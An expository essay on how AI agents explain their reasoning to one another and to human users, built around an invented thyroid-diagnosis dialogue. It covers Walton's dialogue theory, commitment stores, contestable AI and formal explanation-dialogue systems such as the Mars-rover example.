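# Explanation Between AI Agents and Explanation to Human Users

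## What explanation, agent and dialogue mean here

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how computer systems can give reasons for what they produce. Most of this research concerns cases where a system has reached a result and a person wants to know why. When several programs work on a problem together, they can also request reasons from one another before any result exists, and those reasons can change the result. Researchers have studied both situations, first with logic-based programs and more recently with teams of language models.

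Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) illustrate the difference with a medical case in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*. Three experts, human or artificial, discuss a patient. A clinical psychologist describes a 48-year-old woman with tiredness, drowsiness, constipation, weight gain, dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The psychologist diagnoses depression and recommends healthy eating and walking. A general practitioner asks for a justification. An endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones, thinks the case looks like an underactive thyroid (hypothyroidism) and notes that the patient has no headache or back pain, which are common in depression. When the general practitioner asks for reasons here too, the endocrinologist answers that dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease are typical of hypothyroidism. The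 psychologist concedes. The three then agree on some blood tests, argue about one more (for a hormone called T3), drop it and close the discussion. Shaheen and colleagues invented the dialogue to show how such a conversation flows, so it is not medical guidance.

Now suppose the patient asks the system why it thinks the trouble is her thyroid. The system might repeat the endocrinologist's words exactly, but they no longer affect the diagnosis. Among the experts, the remark about dry skin and family history led the psychologist to abandon depression as the diagnosis. For the patient, the same remark explains a decision the experts have already made. The exchange among the experts is inter-agent explanation, and the one with the patient is a user dialogue. In both, the explainer gives the reasons and the explainee receives them.

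### Agents

Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of an agent. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) propose that an agent is a computer system situated in an environment where it can act flexibly, without direct human intervention, to meet its design objectives. A flexible system responds promptly to changes, takes the initiative where appropriate, and interacts with other agents and people. A thermostat senses a room and acts on it unaided, but it is not an agent under this definition because it lacks this flexibility. An artificial endocrinologist would meet the flexibility requirement because it offers a diagnosis without being asked and answers the general practitioner's challenge.

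The environment condition is harder to meet. Jennings and colleagues say that MYCIN, a medical advice program of the 1970s, was not an agent, because it got all its information through a user and gave back only advice. A program that only read case notes and exchanged messages with two colleagues would be a borderline case under this condition. Shaheen and colleagues use "agent" more loosely, for any human or artificial participant in the discussion who has private knowledge.

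A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact to solve a problem beyond any one agent's knowledge or abilities. According to Jennings and colleagues, each agent has a limited viewpoint, no central controller directs the system, the data are stored in several places, and the agents compute without waiting for one another. The thyroid experts fit this description, except that they take turns. Neither can reach the diagnosis alone, because at the start only the psychologist has the patient's history, and only the endocrinologist has the rule that dry skin together with autoimmune disease in the family points to hypothyroidism.

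The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is an influential design that takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do. Its beliefs are its information about its surroundings, its desires are the states of affairs it might pursue, and its intentions are those it has chosen and committed resources to. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, works out its options, filters them into intentions and acts. The thyroid case doesn't require this design, but an endocrinologist agent built on it might have the belief that the patient has dry skin, the desires to confirm hypothyroidism and to rule out anaemia, and the intention to order two hormone tests. Because the beliefs, desires and intentions are explicit data structures, the program can cite a belief or a goal as its reason for an action.

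### Moves in a dialogue

When the general practitioner asks "Can you justify your diagnosis of depression?", the question obliges the psychologist to reply. J. L. Austin and John Searle, the philosophers who founded the modern theory of such speech acts, classified utterances by the effects that speakers intend and achieve. Programmers most need the theory's distinction between content and force. The psychologist's verdict and the general practitioner's question have the same content, that the patient has depression, but they differ in force because the psychologist asserts it while the general practitioner demands backing for it.

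A locution is a type of move, such as asserting, asking for a justification or retracting. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) describes an utterance as two layers, with the locution as a wrapper around the topic. The same locutions can therefore be used for thyroid disease or anything else the agents can represent. Researchers turned to dialogue games because general-purpose agent languages leave a program with too many possible utterances at every turn.

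A dialogue game is a set of rules for how a conversation begins, which kinds of utterance are allowed, which may follow which, what each commits the speaker to, who speaks next and when the conversation ends. Unlike the games of economic theory, dialogue games have no payoffs, and many have no winner. In the thyroid case, one rule requires the psychologist to justify or withdraw the diagnosis of depression. Another requires all three experts to agree before the discussion ends, so the psychologist can keep discussing the T3 test after the other two have voted to stop.

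Applying such rules requires a record of what each participant has said. This is usually a commitment store, a public list of the statements that a participant currently stands by. After the opening turn, the psychologist's store contains seven observations about the patient, the diagnosis of depression, two pieces of advice and the family history. If the psychologist privately stops believing the diagnosis but says nothing, it stays in the store. The logician Charles Hamblin, whose work made such stores standard, stated explicitly that a store need not match the speaker's real beliefs. An observer who reads the store learns what an agent has publicly committed to defending, which may or may not be what drives the agent's behaviour.

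### Types of dialogue

Most of this literature uses the classification of dialogues that the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. They sort dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each wants and what they want jointly. All of their six types except negotiation and quarrelling occur in the thyroid case, or easily could.

| Type | Starting point | What the participants try to do | In the thyroid case |
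|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One participant believes that another knows the answer | Get the answer | The general practitioner might ask the psychologist for the patient's age |
| Inquiry | No single participant knows the answer | Find and check evidence for or against a hypothesis | The experts work out which illness fits the symptoms |
| Persuasion | Opinions conflict | Bring the other side to accept a claim | The endocrinologist argues against depression |
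| Deliberation | The group faces a practical choice | Agree on what to do | The experts choose the blood tests |

Shaheen and colleagues class the whole discussion as inquiry because, they say, it begins from a need for proof, whereas deliberation begins from a need for action. The label fits the diagnosis better than it fits the tests. Whether to measure T3 is a question about what to do, and people who settle such a question together are deliberating, by McBurney and Parsons' definition. The mismatch matters little, since McBurney and Parsons also observe that most actual dialogues, between people or between programs, mix the types.

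The exchange is a joint search because the experts pool facts and rules to reach an answer neither had at the start. The endocrinologist could name hypothyroidism only because the psychologist had just read out the history. The rest of the exchange can still look like persuasion by someone who knew all along, since the endocrinologist names the condition at the first opportunity.

Inquiry also comes in stricter and looser forms. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, describes a strict form in which a statement, once accepted, stays accepted to the end. The thyroid discussion doesn't fit this form, because the general practitioner accepts the T3 test twice and the group then drops it. Walton allows that accepted statements may not stay accepted where opinions conflict and uncertainty is greater, and treats cooperation as the feature that remains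 in such cases.

### When "why?" asks for an explanation

The 1995 list does not include explanation. Walton took it up later and began by distinguishing it from argument. The test in *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) is whether the statement at issue is an accepted fact or still in doubt. If it is in doubt, the reasons for it form an argument, meant to remove the doubt. If the hearer accepts the statement but does not understand it, the reasons form an explanation. For example, nobody doubts that cows can digest grass, so an account of their digestive enzymes explains the fact and does not try to prove it.

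An explanation dialogue here takes place between an explainer who understands something and an explainee who accepts it but does not fully understand it. In Walton's example, Bob asks Arlene how to make an office photocopier print on both sides when the originals are one-sided. He has used such machines before, but not this one. Arlene tells him only the steps for that job. The explanation succeeds if understanding passes from Arlene to Bob, and *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) adds a way to test whether it has. Arioua's *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* makes the explainee's acceptance part of the definition by requiring the topic to be a formula that both parties already agree is true.

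The question "why?" can request either an argument or an explanation. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, give the example of Allen, who wants a city to preserve its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks why they are so valuable. She may doubt that they are, or she may accept it and want to understand why. Bex and Walton conclude that logic cannot distinguish the two kinds of request and that one has to look at the context of the conversation. Hamblin's early system avoided the problem by treating every why-question as a request for an argument.

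In the thyroid case, the general practitioner's challenge to the diagnosis of depression is clearly a request for an argument, because the diagnosis is in doubt. The patient's question is less clear. She is asking for an explanation if she accepts that her thyroid is the cause. If she suspects a mistake, she is asking for an argument, and a system that assumes she agrees will not address her doubt.

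The endocrinologist's question to the psychologist, "Why do you want to test for T3?", is harder to classify. The endocrinologist has just agreed to the other tests and left T3 out, so by Walton's test the question seems to be a request for an argument. But Shaheen and colleagues encode it as a request for an explanation because, they say, the endocrinologist already has the rule behind the T3 test and is confused about why the psychologist would apply it here.

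Much of what agents give one another as explanation is therefore argument by Walton's standard. Shaheen and colleagues provide separate locutions for requests to justify, to explain and to clarify, and count all of them as explanatory. This wider usage makes sense for inter-agent explanation, because a narrower one would exclude the endocrinologist's remark about dry skin and family history, which changed the diagnosis.

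### From expert systems to explaining agents

Explanation to users came first, and *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) traces it to MYCIN. To help with debugging, MYCIN could originally print an English version of the rule it was working on. Its developers found this insufficient and had the program keep a trace, a record of the rules it applied. When MYCIN asked for information, the user could type WHY to see the chain of rules behind the request, and HOW retraced the rules that had led to a conclusion. The limits of this method became clear when William Clancey tried to teach from the same rules. One of them forbade tetracycline for children under seven. The trace could show that the program had used this rule, but the system did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth.

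Southwick also separates two senses of explanation. The first is a hypothesis that accounts for an observation, as "it is raining" explains why a dog comes in soaking wet. Finding such a hypothesis is a way of solving a problem. The second is an account of how a system reached its hypothesis, which the builders of expert systems wanted to show their users. This distinction is similar to the later contrast between explanation among AI agents and explanation to human users, except that Southwick's problem-solver works alone.

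The web page *An 'AI in Design' View of Design* (1997) lists both explanation that makes a system's reasoning visible to the user and explanation that helps the agents in a multi-agent system argue, negotiate and resolve conflicts. Formal dialogue systems entered multi-agent research at about the same time, and the examples Prakken cites begin in 1998. Work on explanation dialogues mostly dealt with explanation to users, with one explainer and one explainee. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) traces this work from Walton's first theory through his formal systems to a version by Arioua and Madalina Croitoru, in which the parties can break off to argue about an explanation and then return to it.

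Shaheen and colleagues explicitly contrast the two uses in a paper published in *Argument and Computation* in 2024 and posted as a preprint in November 2025. They write that most of the literature is about explaining a system's workings to a human user, while they study explanation as part of the agents' own reasoning. They knew of no earlier work that combined an explanatory dialogue with an inquiry dialogue for this purpose.

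Shaheen and colleagues claim only modest novelty and concede that mixing types of dialogue is not formally new. Bex and Walton had already described inquiries in which the participants build explanations together and test them with arguments. Those inquiries aim to produce an explanation of what happened, whereas the thyroid experts use explanations while working towards another result. Shaheen and colleagues also combine explanation between the experts and explanation to the patient in one design. The system records the reasons that the experts exchange, and a separate user dialogue can draw on that record to answer the patient.

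## Who is addressed, and what the explanation does

If all three experts in the thyroid case are programs, their exchange differs from the conversation with the patient in two ways. The explanation is addressed to an agent rather than a person, and the reasons can still change the diagnosis. These differences can occur separately, since a person can receive an explanation while the result is still open, and an agent can receive one when it is too late to change anything.

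| Explainee | The explanation can still change the result | The explanation can no longer change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A doctor reads the system's reasons and objects, and the system reconsiders its recommendation | A patient asks why the system thinks the trouble is her thyroid |
| An agent | The general practitioner asks the psychologist to justify the diagnosis of depression | A manager agent asks another agent why it did not finish yesterday's task |

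Shaheen and colleagues say that the user of their system could be either the patient or the physician in charge, and both could receive the same recommendation with the same reasons. But the physician might know that a new medicine is drying the patient's skin. If the system can reconsider its recommendation in light of this, the recommendation is not final.

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in general should allow for such objections. In their example, a bank's program gives loans only to people in continuous employment, which excludes anyone who has taken a career break. An applicant learns that she was refused because of her career breaks. She replies that her employer encouraged her to take them for training, and the bank amends the rule to allow exceptions. To do this, the bank's system needs what Leofante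 and colleagues call a redress method, a way of correcting its decisions after a successful objection. Without one, the applicant could receive the same explanation and make the same objection, but the refusal would stand. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on whether there is a procedure for acting on objections, as well as on what the explanation says.

The manager's question is based on a case in *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yan, Nardin and colleagues, where operator agents tell manager agents how they completed a task or why they did not. The answer cannot finish yesterday's task, but it may lead the manager to give tomorrow's task to another agent. Similarly, the patient's conversation cannot change the diagnosis, but it may persuade her to go for the blood tests. Whether an explanation can change the result therefore depends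 on which result is meant. For a system that recommends something, the natural result to consider is the recommendation itself.

Researchers have not studied the four combinations equally. Leofante and colleagues reviewed work on contesting automated decisions and found that people always do the contesting. They see no reason for this limit, and their own scheme lets another program object just as a person can.

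### The removal test

We can test whether an explanation is part of the reasoning by deleting it and asking whether the result could differ. This test treats one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, an idea that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* traces to David Hume.

Shaheen and colleagues come close to running this test when they write an alternative ending to the thyroid discussion. In the original, the endocrinologist asks why the psychologist wants to measure the hormone T3. The psychologist answers that this would rule out an overactive thyroid, and the endocrinologist then argues that the test is unnecessary. In the alternative, the endocrinologist argues against the test without asking first. The psychologist gives in both times, and the discussion is shorter without the question. But unlike the original, the alternative leaves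 the T3 test in the agreement store, the shared list of statements the experts have accepted, even though the psychologist has just given it up.

The request for an explanation made this difference, not the psychologist's answer. Under the rules of the dialogue, such a request takes an agreed item off the list before anyone replies, so the T3 test would still come off the list if one deleted only the answer. It makes more sense to delete the question and answer together, because asking for reasons can itself put a claim back in doubt. The example is also invented, so it illustrates what the rules do but cannot show how often real explanations change real decisions.

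Agents can also exchange explanations that have no effect on the result. For example, two agents might explain their answers to each other at length, after which a third program counts only the answers they gave before the exchange. The explanations come before the result, and an observer might mistake them for a genuine discussion, but they fail the removal test because they cannot affect the vote.

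An explanation that the explainee considers and rejects is different, because it could have changed the outcome. The psychologist defends the diagnosis of depression by saying that the symptoms are typical of it. This persuades nobody, and the experts would probably have settled on hypothyroidism without hearing it. But if the endocrinologist had not noticed that the patient lacked headache and back pain, the diagnosis of depression might have stood. If the psychologist had offered no explanation, the diagnosis would have had to be withdrawn, since an agent that cannot justify a challenged claim has to retract it.

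The test can therefore check either whether a particular explanation made a difference on one occasion or whether any explanation given at that point could have made one. The table above uses the second version, but measuring how much explanations actually contribute requires the first. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, that measurement means comparing many runs with the explanation and many without it.

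The two versions also give different answers when an explanation only confirms the result. The general practitioner asks why the endocrinologist diagnoses hypothyroidism, gets a satisfactory answer, and the diagnosis stands. It would also have stood if nobody had asked, because the rules treat anything the experts leave unchallenged as agreed. The explanation therefore made no difference on this occasion. But the question was still a check, because a poor answer could have led the general practitioner to oppose the diagnosis. If the general practitioner would have accepted any answer, the exchange would have been a formality.

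Redundant explanations are also a problem for the test. If two agents give the same good reason, deleting either one changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither mattered. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the similar example of someone who presses the remote control to unlock a car that his wife has already unlocked with the key. Either action would have been enough. Deleting both explanations at once solves the problem. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal model of causation, which the survey recommends, allows for this because a cause can be a set of events, provided the set has no irrelevant members.

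In the loan case, Leofante and colleagues point out that the applicant could contest the refusal without knowing the reason for it. So deleting the explanation would not always prevent a revision. But she would have no particular reason to mention her training, and she could not object to the rule about career breaks unless she learned that it existed.

### Does the explainee have to understand?

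The removal test shows what an explanation does, but it does not define explanation. Definitions differ most over whether the explainee has to understand anything.

*Not just for humans*, by Omicini, defines explanation most permissively, purely as an act of the explainer. Omicini borrows the term "semiotic register" from research on mathematics teaching. A register is a system of signs for representing things, such as algebra, drawing or ordinary language. For example, an equation, a picture or a phrase can represent a straight line. Explaining something means expressing it again, either in a different register or in another form within the same one. The act "does neither require nor ensure" understanding, although an explainer who knows something about the explainee can aim for it.

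Omicini supports this mainly with the example of a textbook, whose author doesn't know who will read it and can only assume a general level of language and background. A student who finishes a chapter as confused as before has still read an explanation. The definition also suits machine explainees, because nobody has to decide whether a program can understand. Engineers can build an agent that re-expresses its reasoning and check that it does so, whether or not the receiving agent understands it. Omicini wants agents to explain themselves first of all to other agents, and this definition removes one obstacle to that.

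This definition is too broad. One of Omicini's examples is rewriting a curve from polar to Cartesian coordinates, which may help a student but need not give a reason for anything. By the same standard, an agent that translates the code "diagnosis(hypothyroidism)" into "she has an underactive thyroid" has explained the diagnosis. The definition also does not require an explanation to be faithful. Omicini remarks that people sometimes make up a rational explanation for an intuition, and a made-up explanation would qualify as easily as the true one. Omicini separately asks that agents represent their own cognitive process, which would rule out both the translation and the made-up explanation, but this requirement is not part of the definition.

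Yan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that to explain is to make someone else understand something by giving reasons or context. Taken literally, this means an explainee who stays confused has not received an explanation. They count agents as possible explainees, so an agent must be able to interpret what it receives and react to it. They exclude components, meaning technical parts of a system that can produce explanations but are too passive to receive them.

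Walton takes a middle position by separating an attempt at explanation from a successful one. Success has eleven conditions. For example, the explainer must have some grasp of how the explainee sees the matter, and the explainee must follow each premise and step of the reasoning and come to understand what was unclear before. If only some of the conditions hold, the explanation is only an attempt. Walton could call many of Omicini's explanations attempts, so the two disagree less than it first appears. But Walton's explainer is always answering someone's question, so the textbook fits his account less well.

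Walton argues that one can model understanding by a participant's commitments, which are public, without looking into anyone's mind. He is answering the usual objection to his approach, that understanding is subjective. The philosopher Carl Hempel kept understanding out of the logic of explanation for this reason. Commitments also have consequences. A customer who orders a hamburger is committed to paying for it, and a participant who withdraws one statement may have to withdraw others that imply it.

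This reply lets a program count as an explainee, because a program can have a commitment store. But it also makes understanding look too easy. A program that stores every message and answers "understood" would acquire all the right commitments but might never use them. Walton himself warns that people who feel sure they have understood something are often wrong.

A better test for a machine is whether it can use what it was told. If the general practitioner agent has understood why dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease point to hypothyroidism, it should be able to apply the rule to the next patient. This idea fits Bex and Walton's dialogue rules, which allow a participant to explain something only if that participant has a suitable explanation scheme (a general pattern of how such things happen) and the other does not. One could then call the explanation successful if the explainee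 acquires the scheme. Some philosophers would say that a program can store and apply a scheme without understanding anything. This matters less to engineers, who need the receiving agent to reason correctly with what it is told.

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the mental work of finding causes, the explanation it produces, and the social process of conveying that explanation to someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a view from cognitive science that explaining is purely a cognitive activity. On that view, an agent could explain something with no one there to receive the explanation. This view doesn't help us compare explanation between agents with explanation to users, because both need a second party.

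Whether the explainee understands an explanation is a separate question from whether it affects the result. A patient can understand her diagnosis perfectly and change nothing. An agent might abandon a correct answer because another agent's message was long and confidently worded, without following its reasoning. It is clearest to call a message an explanation if it offers someone reasons or causes, and to ask separately whether the explainee understood it and whether it could change the result. By this definition, a reply that the explainee ignores is still an explanation, as Omicini would want, but a mere translation is not.

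### Justification, argument and plain facts

Ordinary English uses "explain" for several of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that people speak of explaining what a word means, how to bake a pie, and why they made a decision, though in the last case they are really justifying it.

A justification gives reasons why a decision is good but, as Yan and colleagues point out, may not describe how the decision was made. Suppose a program diagnoses hypothyroidism mainly because most patients at that clinic have it, but cites the patient's dry skin when asked why. Dry skin may be a good reason for the diagnosis, but it isn't why the program made it. Shaheen and colleagues describe a dialogue system by Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma that openly aims to find reasons supporting a classifier's output, whatever went on inside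 the classifier. One side defends the output by citing a similar past case with the same outcome, and the other replies with counterexamples or differences between the cases. MYCIN's trace had the opposite fault in that it showed which rule the program had used, but not why the rule was a good one.

In the experts' dialogue, "justify" has another meaning. An expert asks for a justification when they do not agree with a claim, for an explanation when they accept it but do not see why it holds, and for a clarification when they do not understand a term. A justification in this sense is close to what Walton calls an argument. It may or may not state the reasons that led the speaker to the claim.

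In Bex and Walton's system, a participant who cannot support a challenged claim has to retract it, but one who cannot explain an accepted claim may say so and the claim stands. An agent that treats a request for explanation as a challenge could therefore withdraw a true claim that nobody had doubted. The opposite mistake could leave a doubtful claim in place.

Bex and Walton's system allows requests for explanation only for claims that both sides accept and that the questioner cannot already explain. The endocrinologist's ambiguous question about T3 could not be such a request, so the endocrinologist would have to challenge the test instead, and the psychologist would have to defend it or drop it. Shaheen et al.'s looser rules are closer to how colleagues talk, but the record shows "explain" where the speaker may well have meant "I doubt this".

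Circular reasoning is another reason to distinguish argument from explanation. Bex and Walton describe a man who tells his bank that his friend Jones will vouch for him and, when the manager asks whether Jones is trustworthy, vouches for Jones himself. His argument is circular and proves nothing. But a circular explanation can be informative, because some processes are circular. In their example, a diabetic who gains weight produces more insulin, which makes him eat more, which makes him gain more weight. An agent that judged this explanation by the standards for arguments would reject a correct description of the illness because it is circular.

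According to Yan and colleagues, an explanation does more than pass on knowledge because it gives reasons and causes. When the psychologist first reads out that the patient has dry skin, the psychologist is only reporting a fact. When the endocrinologist later cites the dry skin to support hypothyroidism, the same fact is part of a reason. Both statements pass the removal test, since the endocrinologist could not have made the diagnosis without the report. The test picks out messages that can affect the result, and many of those are not explanations. If agents in an experiment exchange reasons and facts together and their answers improve, the improvement may be due to the facts alone.

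### Cases with more than one audience

In a debate, two language models argue for opposite answers, addressing each other, while a human judge listens and chooses between them. Walton discusses a similar situation in court, where a scientist has to explain a finding to a jury quite differently than she would to a colleague. The result of the debate is the judge's verdict, and deleting one side's explanation could change it. The judge is therefore an explainee with the power to decide, like the doctor who can reopen a recommendation. If a model revises its own case after reading its opponent's, the opponent's message is also inter-agent explanation. A debater has reason to write for the judge rather than the opponent, and might skip a technical point that would have answered the other model but that the judge couldn't follow. Experiments are needed to test whether judges reach better answers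 this way.

A person may also send a program to receive the explanation. Suppose the loan applicant has a software assistant that deals with the bank. The bank's system explains the refusal to the assistant, which has information about the training, raises the objection and gets the decision reversed. The explainee is an agent, and the explanation changes the result. The applicant may learn only that she has her loan. If she then asks her assistant what happened, she starts a user dialogue with a different explainer, about a decision that has already been made. It would be a mistake to merge the two dialogues and say that the bank had explained its decision to her, because she may understand nothing of what it told the assistant.

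Such arrangements have human precedents. Some of the researchers that Leofante and colleagues reviewed propose that third parties should contest decisions on behalf of people who could not do it well alone. A program in this role would need a way to find grounds for an objection, and it could exchange messages with the bank in a formal language the applicant could not read. This might serve her better than an explanation she could read but not act on, but she would depend on the program to tell her about anything it had chosen not to contest.

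In the last case, the system could show the patient a transcript of everything the thyroid experts wrote, after they have finished. The same messages would then move from one cell of the table to another. The four combinations therefore classify uses of an explanation, so a single text can belong to more than one of them.

It is also doubtful whether showing the patient the transcript explains anything to her. By Omicini's definition, the experts gave explanations, but the system only copied them without re-expressing anything. By Walton's, the system has not even made a serious attempt to explain. The experts were not responding to the patient's question, and they had no reason to consider what she already knew or to avoid technical terms. She would read that they proposed a T3 test, accepted it and dropped it, and she might reasonably wonder whether she still needs one. How much outsiders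 can learn from such records is partly an empirical question. If the agents' designers tell them that patients will read the transcript, the agents may start writing for the patient, and the record may then be easier to read but a poorer guide to what persuaded the experts.

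## How an explanation dialogue with a user works

A patient who reads the thyroid experts' transcript has to work out what it means on her own. In an explanation dialogue, she can ask the system questions and it answers them. Designers of such a dialogue need rules for who may say what, and a way for the system to check whether she has understood.

### Walton's basic system

Walton's dialogue system, CE, has an opening stage, an explanation stage and a closing stage. A dialogue opens when the explainer asserts something that both parties accept, for example that a patient has an underactive thyroid. The explainee asks for an explanation, and the explainer must either attempt one or admit to having none. After an attempt, the explainee can say they understand or ask for more. The parties take turns and make one move at a time. Each type of move has conditions for when a speaker may make it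 and what must follow.

A user's "I see" is weak evidence of the transfer of understanding that Walton requires, so in the closing stage the parties switch to an examination dialogue to test whether the transfer took place. After Arlene has told Bob how to make the photocopier print on both sides, she might ask him to talk her through the next job. If he can't, the explanation has failed, even if he felt satisfied with it.

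Examination is harder for a program. If the patient answers "dry skin and family history", she might understand the diagnosis or just remember the words. Asking her about another patient would show which, but someone has to write such questions for every topic the system covers. The patient may also resent software quizzing her about her own illness.

### A list of what the user has not understood

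Walton regarded CE as a minimal system for others to extend. Arioua and Croitoru extend it by letting either party return to an earlier point in the conversation and by adding two records. The first is a commitment store for the explainer, which makes it possible to notice when an explanation contradicts something the explainer said before. The second lists the statements the explainee has not yet understood. A request for an explanation adds a statement to this list, and an acknowledgement removes it. The explanation counts as successful if the list is empty at the end.

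Their example is a dialogue about why coal is black. The explainer offers an explanation made up of several statements, and the explainee does not understand one of them and asks about it. The list now holds two items, the blackness of coal and the obscure statement. The explainer explains the statement and the explainee acknowledges this, which removes one item. But the explanation as a whole still makes no sense to the explainee, so the explainer goes back and tries a different one. This works, and the list is empty. (Taken literally, one of the rules forbids the explainee's follow-up question. It bars participants from replying to their own moves, and here the explainee replies to their own complaint.)

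Another rule prevents circular explanations. The explainer may not explain a statement by citing anything still on the list, so the parties cannot keep explaining A by B and B by A. The rule also excludes some good explanations. If a user asked "why?" at each step of Bex and Walton's circle of weight gain, insulin and eating, the explainer could not give the last link, because weight gain would still be on the list.

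Explainees also cannot withdraw an acknowledgement. If a user says "yes, I follow" and realizes two steps later that she didn't, she cannot put the item back on the list. Arioua and Croitoru know that people sometimes only think they have understood, but they set this aside for simplicity. They also concede that an empty list doesn't prove understanding, and they mention Walton's examination as an alternative test.

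The list does not help a user who understands a statement but thinks it is false. In the coal example, the explanation relies on the Earth being more than a million years old, which the explainee may find implausible. After any attempt at explanation, the parties can therefore switch to an argument about one of its statements. The explainer defends the statement, the explainee challenges it, and then they return to the explanation where they left it. They cannot start a new explanation inside the argument, so an explainee who finds the defence obscure has to challenge it or give in.

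If the explainer wins the argument, the disputed statement comes off the list of things the explainee doesn't understand. This treats persuasion as a kind of understanding, but an explainee might concede that the Earth is old enough without seeing what its age has to do with the colour of coal. This problem is limited because the original question stays on the list until the explainee acknowledges an answer to it.

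Arioua and Croitoru prove that an explanation dialogue ends after finitely many moves, provided that each statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation is finite. The proof also relies on the rules against repeating a reply or withdrawing an acknowledgement. In the longest possible dialogue, the explainee asks about every statement, receives an explanation each time and understands none of them, so the proof does not guarantee that the dialogue succeeds. They leave open whether the result still holds when the parties switch to argument, which is when one would most expect a long conversation.

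### Finding where two accounts diverge

Arioua and Croitoru assume that the explainer has explanations to give and do not specify where these come from. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) takes them from the BDI agent's trace. It also assumes a different kind of explainee, one who expected the agent to do something else. The person and the agent each have a trace of what they think happened, and they reveal parts of their traces to each other until they find a difference.

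An agent in the simplified language follows plans, each of which has conditions, a set of changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. The agent repeatedly takes in new perceptions, chooses the highest-priority plan whose conditions hold, and carries it out. In the example, a Mars rover has to drive from its starting point to a waypoint and then to a site where it will drill for a sample. It may make each drive only if it believes the terrain is safe. It reaches the waypoint and stops.

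| Step | What the agent does at this step | The person's trace | The rover's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Acts | The rover reaches the waypoint | The same |
| 15 | Perceives | The terrain is safe, as it has been since step 6 | The terrain is no longer safe |
| 16 | Chooses a plan | The plan for driving to the drilling site | No plan applies |
| 17 | Acts | The rover drives on | The rover stays where it is |

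The person asks why the rover did not drive on at step 17. The rover finds no such drive in its trace, so it asks why the person thinks there should have been one. The person names the plan for the second drive and claims that the rover chose it at step 16. The rover asks why it would have chosen that plan, and the person goes through the plan's three conditions. The person says that the rover had been at the waypoint since step 14 and had had the goal of reaching the site since step 11, and the rover agrees with both claims. The person then says that the terrain had been safe since step 6, but the rover objects that it was no longer safe from step 15. The person asks why. The rover answers that it perceived the change at step 15, and the dialogue ends, because a perception comes from outside the program and the rover has no further reason to cite.

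The person does most of the explaining here. The rover contributes one objection and one perception, which are enough to show the person which assumption was wrong. The method suits an engineer who knows the rover's plans. Someone who doesn't know them couldn't answer the rover's first question, just as the thyroid patient couldn't answer if the system asked which of its rules should have led to a different diagnosis. Dennis and Oren intend a person to take one side of the dialogue, but in their tests software agents played both parts, including the one labelled "human". They chose the published examples from a large number of generated dialogues because these made intuitive sense. Many of the others included points that a human reader would find redundant.

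To detect the disagreement, each participant keeps, besides their own trace, a record of what the other has asserted and a record of what the other has ruled out. Both records start empty. When the rover states that the terrain was not safe from step 15, the person records that the rover has ruled out safe terrain from that step. This conflicts with the person's own trace, which still has safe terrain at step 15, so the person has located the disagreement.

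Dennis and Oren prove several properties of these dialogues. The participants' records of each other stay accurate, and there is always a legal reply to a move that still needs one. Every dialogue ends, because the questions lead back in time, from an action to the plan behind it, from the plan to the beliefs that triggered it, and from those beliefs to a perception or an earlier plan. No question can go back beyond step 0. If the two traces differ over an action, some dialogue will find the source of the difference, which is a plan that one participant doesn't know, a disagreement about which plan has priority, or a perception.

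This last result requires the participants to ask the right questions, since they could miss the source by accepting too much. Dennis and Oren therefore add a strategy of asking "why?" about every point of disagreement and never accepting one. They prove that participants who follow it still always have a legal reply.

The dialogue counts as having found the source of a misunderstanding even if only one participant has found it. In another example, a robot inspects a nuclear waste store where both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection. The two plans have equal priority, and the robot inspects the barrels. The person, who believes that the walls come first, asks why it did not inspect them. Each names the plan they think applied, the person states that the wall plan has priority, and the dialogue ends. The robot now knows what the misunderstanding was, but the person, whom the explanation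 was for, does not. Dennis and Oren remark that the robot could easily tell the person, but their dialogue has no move for doing so. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, published a year earlier, Dennis and Oren (2021) ranked all plans in a strict order, so two plans could not tie.

The proofs also assume that both participants apply the rules of the language correctly, so they do not cover a person who forgets a belief or overlooks a plan that applies. The dialogue cannot establish whether the terrain was actually dangerous. If dust on the camera caused a false reading, the person would learn what the rover perceived but nothing about the dust.

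### A protocol drawn from recorded conversations

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) objected that existing models of explanation dialogue were idealised and not based on data. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. However, all 398 came from only 20 transcripts, and five court transcripts supplied 145 of them. The researchers labelled each stretch of text by hand, for instance as a why-question, an explanation, an acknowledgement or a counterargument. They then grouped the labels and built a protocol from the sequences they found.

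Much of an explanation dialogue with a user resembles the theoretical systems. A questioner can acknowledge an explanation, ask a follow-up question or start an argument, and after an argument the parties return to the explanation. This supports Arioua and Croitoru's decision to let users switch to argument, although arguments were common only between people and rare in conversations with chatbots. Real explainers also asked the other person questions to find out what they wanted to know. Arioua and Croitoru's explainer can't do this, but a system that answers patients would need to.

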